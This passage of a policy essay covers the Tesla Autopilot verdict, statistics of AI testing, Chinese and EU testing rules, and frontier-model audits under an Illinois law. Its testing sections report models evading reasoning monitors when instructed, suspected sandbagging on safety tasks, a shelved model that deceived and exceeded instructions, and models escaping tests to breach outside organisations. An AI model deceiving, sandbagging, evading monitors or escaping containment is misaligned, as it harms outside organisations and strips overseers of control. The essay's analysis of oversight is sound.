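
They also criticised the name "Autopilot" for giving drivers an exaggerated idea of what the system could do.

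Tesla (2025) argued in its motion to overturn the verdict that McGee alone caused the crash. His foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control, and he admitted that he wouldn't have crashed if he had paid attention. Tesla also argued that no car in 2019 could have prevented the crash, and that he had neither read nor followed its warnings.

McGee's admission shows that the crash wouldn't have happened without his carelessness, but Tesla's design may also have contributed, because he might have watched the road if Autopilot had been unavailable there or had warned him to look up. But many drivers without Autopilot also crash while reaching for a phone. The argument about other cars is a stronger objection to requiring better braking than to restricting where Autopilot worked.

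In its appeal brief, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce adds that braking for objects outside the lane could make a car stop for imaginary hazards and cause rear-end collisions. The Chamber and its allies fear that companies will abandon useful safety features if adding one exposes them to liability for leaving out others. They might, but they could also respond by checking more carefully that drivers are awake and looking ahead.

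Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page listed the appeal as pending in August, and no ruling has been reported since. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*.

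The appeal could greatly change how much Tesla pays. Tesla argues that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times its own share of the compensation, and that the US Constitution limits them to an amount equal to that share. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise group, argues that Tesla should pay no punitive damages because it followed industry standards, tried to reduce misuse and was less at fault than the driver.

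| Result of the appeal | Tesla pays | Share of the $129 million loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict stands | $243 million | 188% |
| Punitive damages limited to three times compensation | $170 million | 132% |
| Punitive damages limited to the same amount as compensation | $85 million | 66% |
| No punitive damages | $43 million | 33% |
| Tesla not liable | Nothing | 0% |

If Tesla expected to pay only 33% of such losses, it would have too little financial reason to add a feature that costs half as much as the harm it prevents. At 188%, it might spend too much on prevention or withdraw a feature that helps most drivers. But many crashes never lead to a verdict, so a high payment in one case may partly offset cases where the company pays little. Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reported that Tesla settled another lawsuit in September over an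 Autopilot death.

The verdict offers less hope to drivers, who are the victims in most fatal Autopilot crashes. Benavides and Angulo were bystanders, so McGee's fault didn't prevent them from recovering Tesla's share of the damages. Marquette University Law School points out that in most US states, a driver who was 67% responsible for his own injuries would get nothing.

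## Testing before release

A recruiter who reads ten applications can't see that a hiring tool is biased if the bias appears only across thousands, so somebody has to test for it before the tool is in use. The EU's AI Act requires the software firm to test the tool before selling it, using measures and "probabilistic thresholds" that the firm chooses in advance.

### From a claim to a decision

If the firm wants to show that its tool doesn't mark people down for having foreign names, it first needs a claim precise enough for a test to disprove. For example, it could claim that replacing a German name with a Turkish one takes an applicant off the shortlist in fewer than 1% of cases. Claiming only that the tool is fair would be too vague.

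Next, the firm chooses the tasks and conditions. It could take real applications of the kind its customers receive, copy each one, changing only the name, and run both versions through the finished tool. The model, instructions and scoring scale should be the ones customers will get. If the customers hire nurses but all the test applications came from programmers, a good result would be weak evidence about how the tool treats nurses.

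The firm should fix the threshold and the number of trials before it sees any results, because afterwards it can always choose a threshold that the tool passed. Repeating the test and reporting only the best result causes a similar problem. A tool right at the limit might have a 5% chance of passing a single test by luck, but a 51% chance of passing at least one of 14 tests on fresh applications.

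The tester then runs the trials and judges the outputs. Language models can answer the same input differently each time, so one run per application may not be enough. Judging is easy if the only question is who made the shortlist. If the tool writes assessments, the tester has to determine whether the second is less favourable than the first, and often uses another AI model to do this when there are thousands of assessments.

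Finally, the firm decides whether to release the tool, fix it or restrict it to jobs where it did well. If the firm fixes the tool, it needs new applications for the next test, since the fix may work only on the cases the firm had already seen.

### Abilities, tendencies and safeguards

| Kind of test | What it measures | How to run it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ability | Whether a model can do something at all | Give it good tools, clear instructions and many attempts |
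| Tendency | How often it does something unprompted | Imitate ordinary use closely |
| Safeguard | Whether protections stop people who want a harmful result | Attack the protections as a determined user would |

Unlike the test with swapped names, which measures a tendency, the tests described in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) measure ability. OpenAI concluded that its Astra model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This made Astra the first model to reach the "Critical" threshold in OpenAI's own safety framework. The framework required stronger safeguards before such a model could be released, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that same month.

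OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* also describes a test of one of the company's safeguards, monitors that read the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. When testers instructed Astra-class models to evade these monitors, the models sometimes could. In OpenAI's overall alignment tests, Astra was less likely than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions. These findings are compatible, because a model may be able to evade a monitor but rarely try, so quoting only one of them would be misleading.

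### What a clean result can prove

Suppose the software firm tests 300 pairs of applications and finds no failures. The true failure rate may still be above zero. If the tool fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. After 300 clean pairs, the firm can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%.

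Small tests prove little. Five runs without a success show only that the true success rate is below 45%, and ten show only that it is below 26%. Showing that it is below 10% takes 29 runs without a success. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies the formula behind these figures to exams in which candidates may use AI.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per day at that rate, with a million uses |
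| --- | --- | --- |
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Showing that a system fails less than once in 10,000 uses takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. At a million uses a day, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would still mean 100 failures daily. That might not matter if the failures were clumsy summaries, but it would if they were dangerous medical answers. The true rate could also be far lower than 1 in 10,000, since a test without failures only rules out higher rates.

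If one trial fails, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, so the firm would need around 47,000 trials with no further failures to support the same claim. A rule that allows no failures also rejects some good systems. A tool that fails once in 100,000 uses is ten times safer than the claim requires, but has about a one-in-four chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials.

Running enough trials to show that a catastrophe is very rare is impractical. Showing that it happens less than once in a billion uses would take three billion trials in which it never occurred. Testers instead try to show that the model lacks the ability to cause the catastrophe, or that several safeguards would all have to fail first. Both arguments depend on judgement as well as statistics.

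### Right once and right every time

The formula assumes independent trials. If the firm ran 30 applications 1,000 times each, it would have 30,000 results but would still know about only 30 applications.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much consistency matters. They wrote 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 groups of four close variants, and 18 models answered each question six times.

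On a single try, the five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would answer all four variants correctly on four tries each, which requires sixteen correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8%.

For example, if a model answers one question six times and gets it right five times, its single-try accuracy is 83%. Only five of the 15 ways to choose four of those answers leave out the wrong one, so the chance that all four are correct is 33%.

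If errors were random, a model with 97% accuracy would get all sixteen answers right only about 61% of the time. The actual figure was much higher, so the errors must cluster on particular questions. That helps users whose tasks the model handles well, but it also means that rerunning the same questions reveals little about the ones the tester left out.

These percentages don't predict how often models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that at least one of several models had got wrong, and 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, so a law that demanded complete consistency would hold AI to a standard that people don't meet.

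### Why a good score can mislead

A test predicts later behaviour only if later use resembles the test. The LessWrong essay *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* criticises OpenAI for drawing broad conclusions about alignment from tests on everyday tasks, and says Anthropic did the same. Such tests are still useful for the software firm, whose tool will do everyday work, but they are much weaker evidence about an agent that has unusual access or an unusual opportunity to cause harm.

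Ability tests can also miss something a model can do because the tester gave it poor tools or too few attempts. A user who tries harder may then succeed. A company that hopes to find no dangerous ability has little reason to try hard, so a rule that requires ability tests needs to specify how much effort is enough.

Some models can recognise that they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.0%, apparently a perfect result, on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. But an OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring was "very worried" that Astra was deliberately doing badly on safety-related tasks it disliked. One researcher's worry isn't proof, but if Astra did this, more trials of the same kind wouldn't help, because its behaviour in tests would no longer be a fair sample of its behaviour elsewhere.

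Even without that problem, a score of 0.0% means little unless we know the number of trials. If there were 500, the true rate could be as high as 0.6%.

The judge may make mistakes too. Kelly and colleagues had one AI model grade the answers and another recheck those marked wrong, and the second model flagged only 3% of them as possibly acceptable. In a safety test, the opposite error, passing a bad answer, matters more. If the judge missed half of all failures, 30,000 apparently clean trials would support only a claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 5,000.

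Finally, the system may change after the test. Kelly and colleagues had to leave out Gemini 3.5 Flash because Google had retired it and was redirecting requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. If the software firm had built and tested its hiring tool on the older model, its customers could have ended up with a different tool even though the firm had changed nothing.

### China's question banks

China has unusually specific rules for testing. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), national standard GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. The "T" means it is recommended, but it supports a filing process that is mandatory for services able to sway public opinion.

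The standard lists 31 types of risk. Some, such as gender discrimination and breaches of privacy, would be familiar elsewhere. Others are political, such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, so passing the test is partly evidence of political conformity.

The provider or another assessor needs three banks of questions and should update them at least monthly:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
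| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

People must check the answers to one sample of 1,000 content questions, and software such as keyword filters or classifiers must check the answers to another. At least 90% of the answers must pass in each check. The 90% threshold is in the main text of the standard, but the size of the question banks and the refusal rates are in an appendix "for reference".

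The third bank is a good idea because without it, a model could pass by refusing every sensitive question. The bank must include questions about China's political system and history, as well as gender, age and health.

A service that gets exactly 900 of 1,000 content questions right could have a true failure rate of almost 12%. The questions concentrate on risky subjects, so this rate doesn't apply to ordinary conversations. The standard applies the 90% mark to the model's raw output, so later filters may catch some of the failures.

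The larger problem is that an average can hide a complete failure on one subject. In a bank of the minimum size, only 50 of the 2,000 content questions might concern gender discrimination. A model that failed all 50 would lose about 25 of the 1,000 points in the sample, and the limit is 100. In the refusal bank, 20 of the 500 questions might concern the same subject. Failing all 20 would mean about 12 missed refusals out of 300, and the limit is 15. So a model could fail every question about gender discrimination and probably still pass. A separate pass mark for each type of risk would solve this, though it would need more questions.

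With fixed numbers, a small company knows what it has to do, and an official can check whether it did. But a company that writes its own questions could choose ones its model already handles well, or train the model on them. The standard requires another internal assessment after "important" updates, so a company could argue that an update wasn't important. The standard's translators also doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts while its companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly.

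### Europe's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but the EU sets no test questions or pass marks for general-purpose models. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 describes one way to carry out the evaluations. Its drafters explain in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* that the code is voluntary, so a company can decline to sign and show another way that it complies with the act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest statement yet of how the EU expects companies to test frontier models.

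Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), model makers decide before release how much risk is acceptable, and they should keep evaluating a model throughout its life. They will often need to use at least state-of-the-art evaluation methods, unless a simpler one can conclusively rule out the risk.

This flexibility is useful because last year's tests may be too easy for current models. But two companies could reach opposite decisions about equally dangerous models, and both could say they had followed the code.

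Outside evaluation limits the company's discretion somewhat. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the final code made it mandatory for signatories, despite earlier talk of dropping it. According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company can skip outside evaluation only if its model is "similarly safe" to one that has already complied with the code, or if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator.

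Both exceptions could end up covering many releases. Models are judged similar partly by their benchmark scores, but two models with the same scores may have very different tendencies. And if few evaluators are qualified, many companies could truthfully say they couldn't find one. Without that exception, though, a shortage of qualified evaluators could delay releases or push companies to use incompetent evaluators.

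### Governments and independent testers

Governments have mostly tested frontier models with the developers' consent. Britain's AI Security Institute works through voluntary agreements, and the US federal review set up in June 2026 is also voluntary.

The EU's AI Office gained its full powers in August 2026. Before then, the EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said that information requests and, where necessary, access to models would become mandatory. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reported her statement and that 40 of the office's 140 staff work on AI safety. Anthropic had already offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. But the power to demand access doesn't mean that officials test every model before its release, and 40 people couldn't do so in much depth.

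Independent testers often have only a few weeks. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, had about four weeks with OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. Suppose five people spend four 40-hour weeks reading records of a model's behaviour, and each record takes five minutes. They could read 9,600, or fewer if they also had to design the test. If none of the 9,600 contained a failure, they could conclude that the failure rate was below about 1 in 3,200. AI judges would speed this up but could also make mistakes.

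A longer test would delay the release, which costs the company money and makes users wait for a better product. But if a tester has little time, its report should state the smallest failure rate the test could have detected, because "We found no problems" could describe 30 trials or 30,000. How much of the model the testers can inspect also matters.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests can stop a release even when no law requires it. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it wouldn't release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, safety chief Saachi Jain explained that the model showed high levels of deception. It would also go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking for directions.

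These faults lie in how the model tends to behave, and they mattered more because it was so capable. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that the model was expected to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at handling tasks without human help. An agent that exceeds its instructions can do more harm when it has less human supervision.

The decision is evidence for light regulation. OpenAI gave up a product launch because of its own tests, and it had a commercial reason to, since customers don't want an agent that deceives them. But this is only one case, and companies have no reason to announce that they relaxed a standard to get a model through. OpenAI also set the bar itself, and outsiders can't tell from "didn't quite meet the bar" how much deception it would have accepted.

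Cancelling a launch also doesn't remove the model from the company's computers. Jain said OpenAI wanted its development to be safe whether a model was inside the company or available to users. Most rules on AI products apply only once the model reaches users.

### When the test itself does harm

The EU act doesn't apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Without this exemption, the software firm might need a conformity assessment before it could test a first version of its hiring tool.

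Tests of AI models harmed outside organisations in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic said a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three other organisations.

The AI Office asked both companies for documents. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) recounts a report that the office found what they volunteered insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said the office's first requests to leading model makers covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, the European Commission's AI scientific panel held a special meeting to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of models.

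Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could begin in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The companies could face fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the lab incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Legal experts had questioned that theory in October because the incidents happened during tests. The underlying question, according to Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), is whether the EU's AI Act covers models that escape a test environment.

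If a model was already on the EU market, its maker had a continuing duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, and it isn't clear that the exemption for testing before release would help the maker. The Commission would need another argument if the model was unreleased.

Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, suggests that a company might "put into service" an AI system by making it available to its own staff in the EU. The act's preamble says that when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service, the model should count as being on the market. The act could therefore cover a model that employees already use for everyday work, even if no customer has seen it.

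There are good objections. The act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The preamble also excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential for providing a product to others and don't affect people's rights. If all the staff who used the model worked in California, it would be harder to argue that the company had put it into service in the EU. Pistillo treats the question as open.

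A separate exemption covers models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Pistillo suggests distinguishing scientific research from research aimed at products, perhaps by borrowing from EU chemicals law, which considers the scale and purpose of the work. A small model built to study deception might qualify as scientific research, while work to make the next commercial model more capable probably wouldn't. Many experiments serve both purposes, so the distinction could be hard to apply.

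*EU AI Act research exemptions under scrutiny* points out that testing "in real-world conditions" isn't exempt. But the term refers to planned trials outside the laboratory, with human participants and official approval. An accidental escape doesn't fit this description well, even though the breached organisations were real.

The best argument for a broad exemption is that companies have to test for dangerous behaviour to find it, and they might run fewer or easier tests if a bad result could lead to a fine. This is a good reason not to punish a company for what a test reveals, but a much weaker reason to exempt it from rules on containing the test. Hugging Face never agreed to take part in OpenAI's experiment. A law could let companies test whatever abilities they like and still require secure test environments, prompt reporting of escapes and compensation for outsiders.

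California's frontier law applies even before a model is released, because it requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally. But its threshold for a catastrophe is so high that a developer could regard a break-in at four organisations as well below it.

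## What an audit examines and how sure it can be

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, only one outside group investigated. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were limited to seven questions agreed in advance and couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from their report.

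An auditor checks whether claims are true and requirements are met, which may involve running tests, reading records and interviewing staff. How much the result proves depends on four questions:

- What does the auditor examine: a model, a finished system or a whole company?
- What is the criterion? It could be a law, a technical standard or the company's own promises.
- What access does the auditor have, and for how long?
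- Who is the audit for? A company's board may want to find faults privately, but a customer needs a conclusion it can trust without seeing the evidence.

The Hugging Face review concerned a single incident, so even a favourable report would have been weak evidence about OpenAI's security in general.

### Checking claims and judging practices

Suppose the software firm says it tested its hiring tool on 3,000 pairs of applications and found no bias. An auditor could verify this from the firm's records. But the test applications might have been unlike the ones the firm's customers receive, and the auditor has to judge the test against an outside standard to find that fault.

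*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors of the leading AI companies should do both. Miles Brundage used to lead policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, an organisation that promotes such audits. The proposed audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

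Verification is the easier half, because the company supplies the criterion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes building assessments around verification, with evaluators confirming or disproving a developer's safety claims. This works only if the claims are specific. If a company claims that its monitors cover every internal use of a model, an evaluator can look for a use they miss, but a claim only to take safety seriously gives the evaluator nothing to check.

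### Black-box, gray-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send inputs to a model and see only its outputs. With gray-box access, the auditor also sees some of what happens in between, such as the probabilities the model gave to different words. White-box access lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and its activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer. Authors draw these boundaries differently. Brundage and colleagues include word probabilities in an audit they describe as black-box, while Goyal and colleagues count them as a step beyond black-box access.

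Access to documents and staff can matter just as much. An auditor who could read the software firm's instructions to the model would quickly spot an instruction to penalise gaps in employment. An auditor with only black-box access would have to think to test for it.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much auditors benefit from deeper access to a model. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, then varied the auditors' size, the number of queries they could make and how much of the target model they could see.

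Seeing inside the model reduced the average error in estimating bias between two groups by only 0.01 to 0.03, while extra queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the auditing network was large enough. The bias was a difference between the model's average outputs, so the outputs already contained the evidence. An auditor who wants to know whether the hiring tool is biased should probably ask to run more applications through it before asking for the weights.

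Access mattered much more when the developer cheated. In this experiment, the developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Auditing networks given only the final answers did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. Those given access to every layer of the model scored about 0.69 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

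The third experiment concerned lies by large language models. On average, the auditing networks scored higher with 100 transcripts and access to one internal layer (0.92) than with 3,000 transcripts alone (0.90), but they had been trained on the same type of lie. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on that type and only 0.67 on new ones, so white-box access does not guarantee that an audit will detect deception. The bias and cheating experiments used tiny models with five input features, and the exact figures may not carry over to frontier models.

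A company shouldn't gain from withholding access. Under the rating scheme in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), if inadequate access leaves even one part of a system unrated, the whole system gets the lowest of four ratings. That is worse than the rating for a system examined and found below the industry's baseline.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their cost estimates are rough, and their dates for the two highest levels assumed that heavy investment would begin soon.

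| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Feasible from (as of January 2026) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions; some internal information | Tests for dangerous abilities; limited attacks on safeguards | Already feasible | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Gray-box access; safety documents, decision records and staff interviews | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive attacks; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
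| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision | Continuous monitoring; reviewing major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Full access for several independent teams | Tamper-evident records; hardware checks; surprise inspections | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

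The levels differ most in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor mostly believes what the company says, and might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 audit should catch sloppy work and cherry-picked results, but it assumes the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor. An AAL-3 audit should expose most concealment. AAL-4 is for situations where a powerful party may try hard to cheat, such as an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

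Brundage and colleagues recommended AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Since then, some outside evaluators have gained much deeper access. In September 2026, the heads of several AI companies called for "embedded" evaluators, who work inside the company. The following month, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments.

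OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. One of them will send six people to work inside OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). That is 24 person-months of work, compared with 18 days for the three people who reviewed the Hugging Face breach.

The Apollo pilot is long enough for AAL-2, but it has a narrower scope, examining whether models try to subvert attempts to align or control them or their successors. OpenAI has also limited what the team can access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the four agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Even employee-level access would not reach AAL-3, since few employees can examine any decision they like.

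### Why audit the whole company

An auditor can be right about one model and wrong about the company's overall risk. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four ways it can happen:

- The auditor examines the company's best-known product, while a riskier model with broader permissions runs internally.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or its instructions to the model after the audit, so the conclusion no longer applies.
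- Each component is safe alone, but the combination isn't. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that carries out many small steps.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model's weights are not. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its safeguards.

The Hugging Face breach supports the case for auditing more than the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the finished model shortly before release couldn't have prevented the breach, which arose much earlier in development. An auditor would have had to look at how OpenAI contained its experiments.

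Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its decision-making together. Hardware records could reveal a large training run that the company hasn't disclosed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calls this the broadest audit scope in the literature, but notes that nobody had proposed auditing whether the people involved understand what they are building. That gap matters more as AI does more of the research.

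Still, a company-wide audit isn't always the right one. An employer choosing a hiring tool needs to know about that tool, and a well-run company can sell a biased product. Brundage and colleagues limit their proposal to companies that develop frontier AI and accept that particular uses need separate checks. Defining what counts as failing an audit of a whole company is also much harder than measuring how often a tool shortlists women.

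### Cost, secrecy and security

An AAL-1 audit would cost a company with $500 million in revenue around 0.1% of that revenue. A software firm with $3 million in annual sales would have to spend 10% to 20% of its annual sales, which is a good reason not to require an audit of every designer. The audit also takes up the audited company's staff time, and its conclusion may be out of date within weeks.

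Companies worry more about their secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, although they had publicly endorsed editorial independence. They feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals. Ideas under discussion included having employees observe evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

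Both measures could make audits less useful. Staff may speak less freely in front of a colleague, and an evaluator who sees only one company can't compare its practices with another's. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators to keep full editorial control and disclose what access they had.

Deep access also creates a security risk, because thieves can target every additional person or laptop that can reach a model's weights. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises or on its devices. They could also use secure enclaves, protected computing environments that let an auditor test a model without either side seeing the other's confidential material. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried this but, according to Brundage and colleagues, only with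 small systems that weren't in commercial use.

These precautions protect information during the audit, but they don't determine what the public may learn from it. A person familiar with the companies' past dealings with evaluators told Reuters that what a lab considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. More data can sometimes make up for less access, as in the bias experiment, but it wouldn't help an auditor publish a main finding that is a trade secret.

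### The Illinois audit, clause by clause

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois act on 6 July 2026. He said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). The act lets companies follow a federal law instead if that law requires equivalent audits and the state's emergency agency has approved it as a substitute.

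Illinois's audit requirement covers developers of frontier models whose revenue is above $500 million. Computing used in later fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold for a frontier model, and affiliates' revenue counts towards the revenue threshold. Developers must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the duty to have a safety framework also starts in 2028. The first auditors may therefore have only a short record of compliance with that duty to examine, although California already requires large developers to have similar frameworks.

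The audit covers the section of the act on safety frameworks, release reports, summaries of risks from internal use, and false statements. Incident reporting and whistleblower protection are in other sections, so the audit doesn't cover them. An auditor would look at how the company's framework deals with incidents, but wouldn't have to check whether the company had reported each incident to the state on time.

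The Illinois General Assembly's final text requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It doesn't require a licence, so an accounting firm that hires the right specialists could qualify. Neither the audited company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.

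The act doesn't define "financial interest". It also treats the conflicts of interest of individual staff more leniently, since the auditor only has to disclose them and explain how it manages them. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, for overlooking pending job offers from the company under review. The Illinois ban may overlook them too.

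**Access.** The auditor must get all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The company can forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on company premises. The act doesn't mention staff interviews or access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that it needs to run the model to check whether the company followed its framework, and the company could reply that its test records are enough.

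In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and recommend ways to improve compliance. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have enough power to carry out the rules, and describe the methods used and the information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign the report.

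Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may redact on the same grounds as in its other safety publications, and must describe and justify what it removes as far as those grounds allow. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years.

Under the act, officials who ask for the report also get access only "with redactions". Another clause exempts any unredacted report they hold from public-records requests, so legislators apparently expected officials to obtain some. But the act doesn't say how, and the attorney general might have to sue an unwilling company to get one.

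This audit matches none of the assurance levels exactly. It covers the company's internal controls, much as an AAL-2 audit does, but it has no minimum duration and doesn't require the auditor to test a model, though even an AAL-1 audit would include model testing. A thorough auditor could do far more than the act requires, but a company can comply by hiring a competent auditor that does much less. The maximum fine for skipping the first audit is $1 million, roughly the price of an AAL-2 audit.

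### Safety or only consistency

The Illinois auditor checks whether a company follows a framework it wrote itself. Suppose one company promises not to release a model until its safeguards have withstood 100 hours of expert attack, but stops after 90. Another promises only "appropriate" testing and does 10 hours. The auditor would have to report the first company's deviation if it was material, but might find that the second had complied. A yearly audit could therefore encourage companies to promise less.

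A company that expects to break a promise can also change the framework. It has to publish its reasons, but it doesn't need anyone's permission.

Checking whether a company follows its own framework still has some value, because outsiders can't tell this from reading the framework. An auditor can discover that managers overruled the safety team or that a promised test never took place, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if a company breaks its own rules. Other people have to judge whether the framework itself is good enough, and publication lets customers, journalists and legislators criticise a weak one.

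Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors compare companies' practices with regulations and industry best practices, as well as the companies' own policies. The Illinois act meets a small part of this proposal by requiring each framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards. But a company could describe a very modest approach, and the auditor's recommendations concern compliance with the act rather than whether the risk is acceptable.

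### Auditing without settled standards

The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Companies can object that no such standards exist for frontier AI. In the United States, the phrase normally refers to rules for auditing financial statements, which don't cover how to judge a test for bioweapons knowledge. Two competent auditors might reach opposite conclusions, and a company could face a penalty after one of them called a deviation material. Brundage and colleagues, who support audits, concede that there is "no universally accepted or sufficiently granular set of auditing criteria".

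One reply is that auditors already have general standards for work outside finance, such as checking a company's emissions or security controls. These standards cover planning, evidence and independence, but the criteria come from elsewhere, which in Illinois means the act and the company's framework. This answers much of the objection when the framework is specific, but less of it when the company promises only "appropriate" testing, because the auditor then has no clear way to decide whether the company complied.

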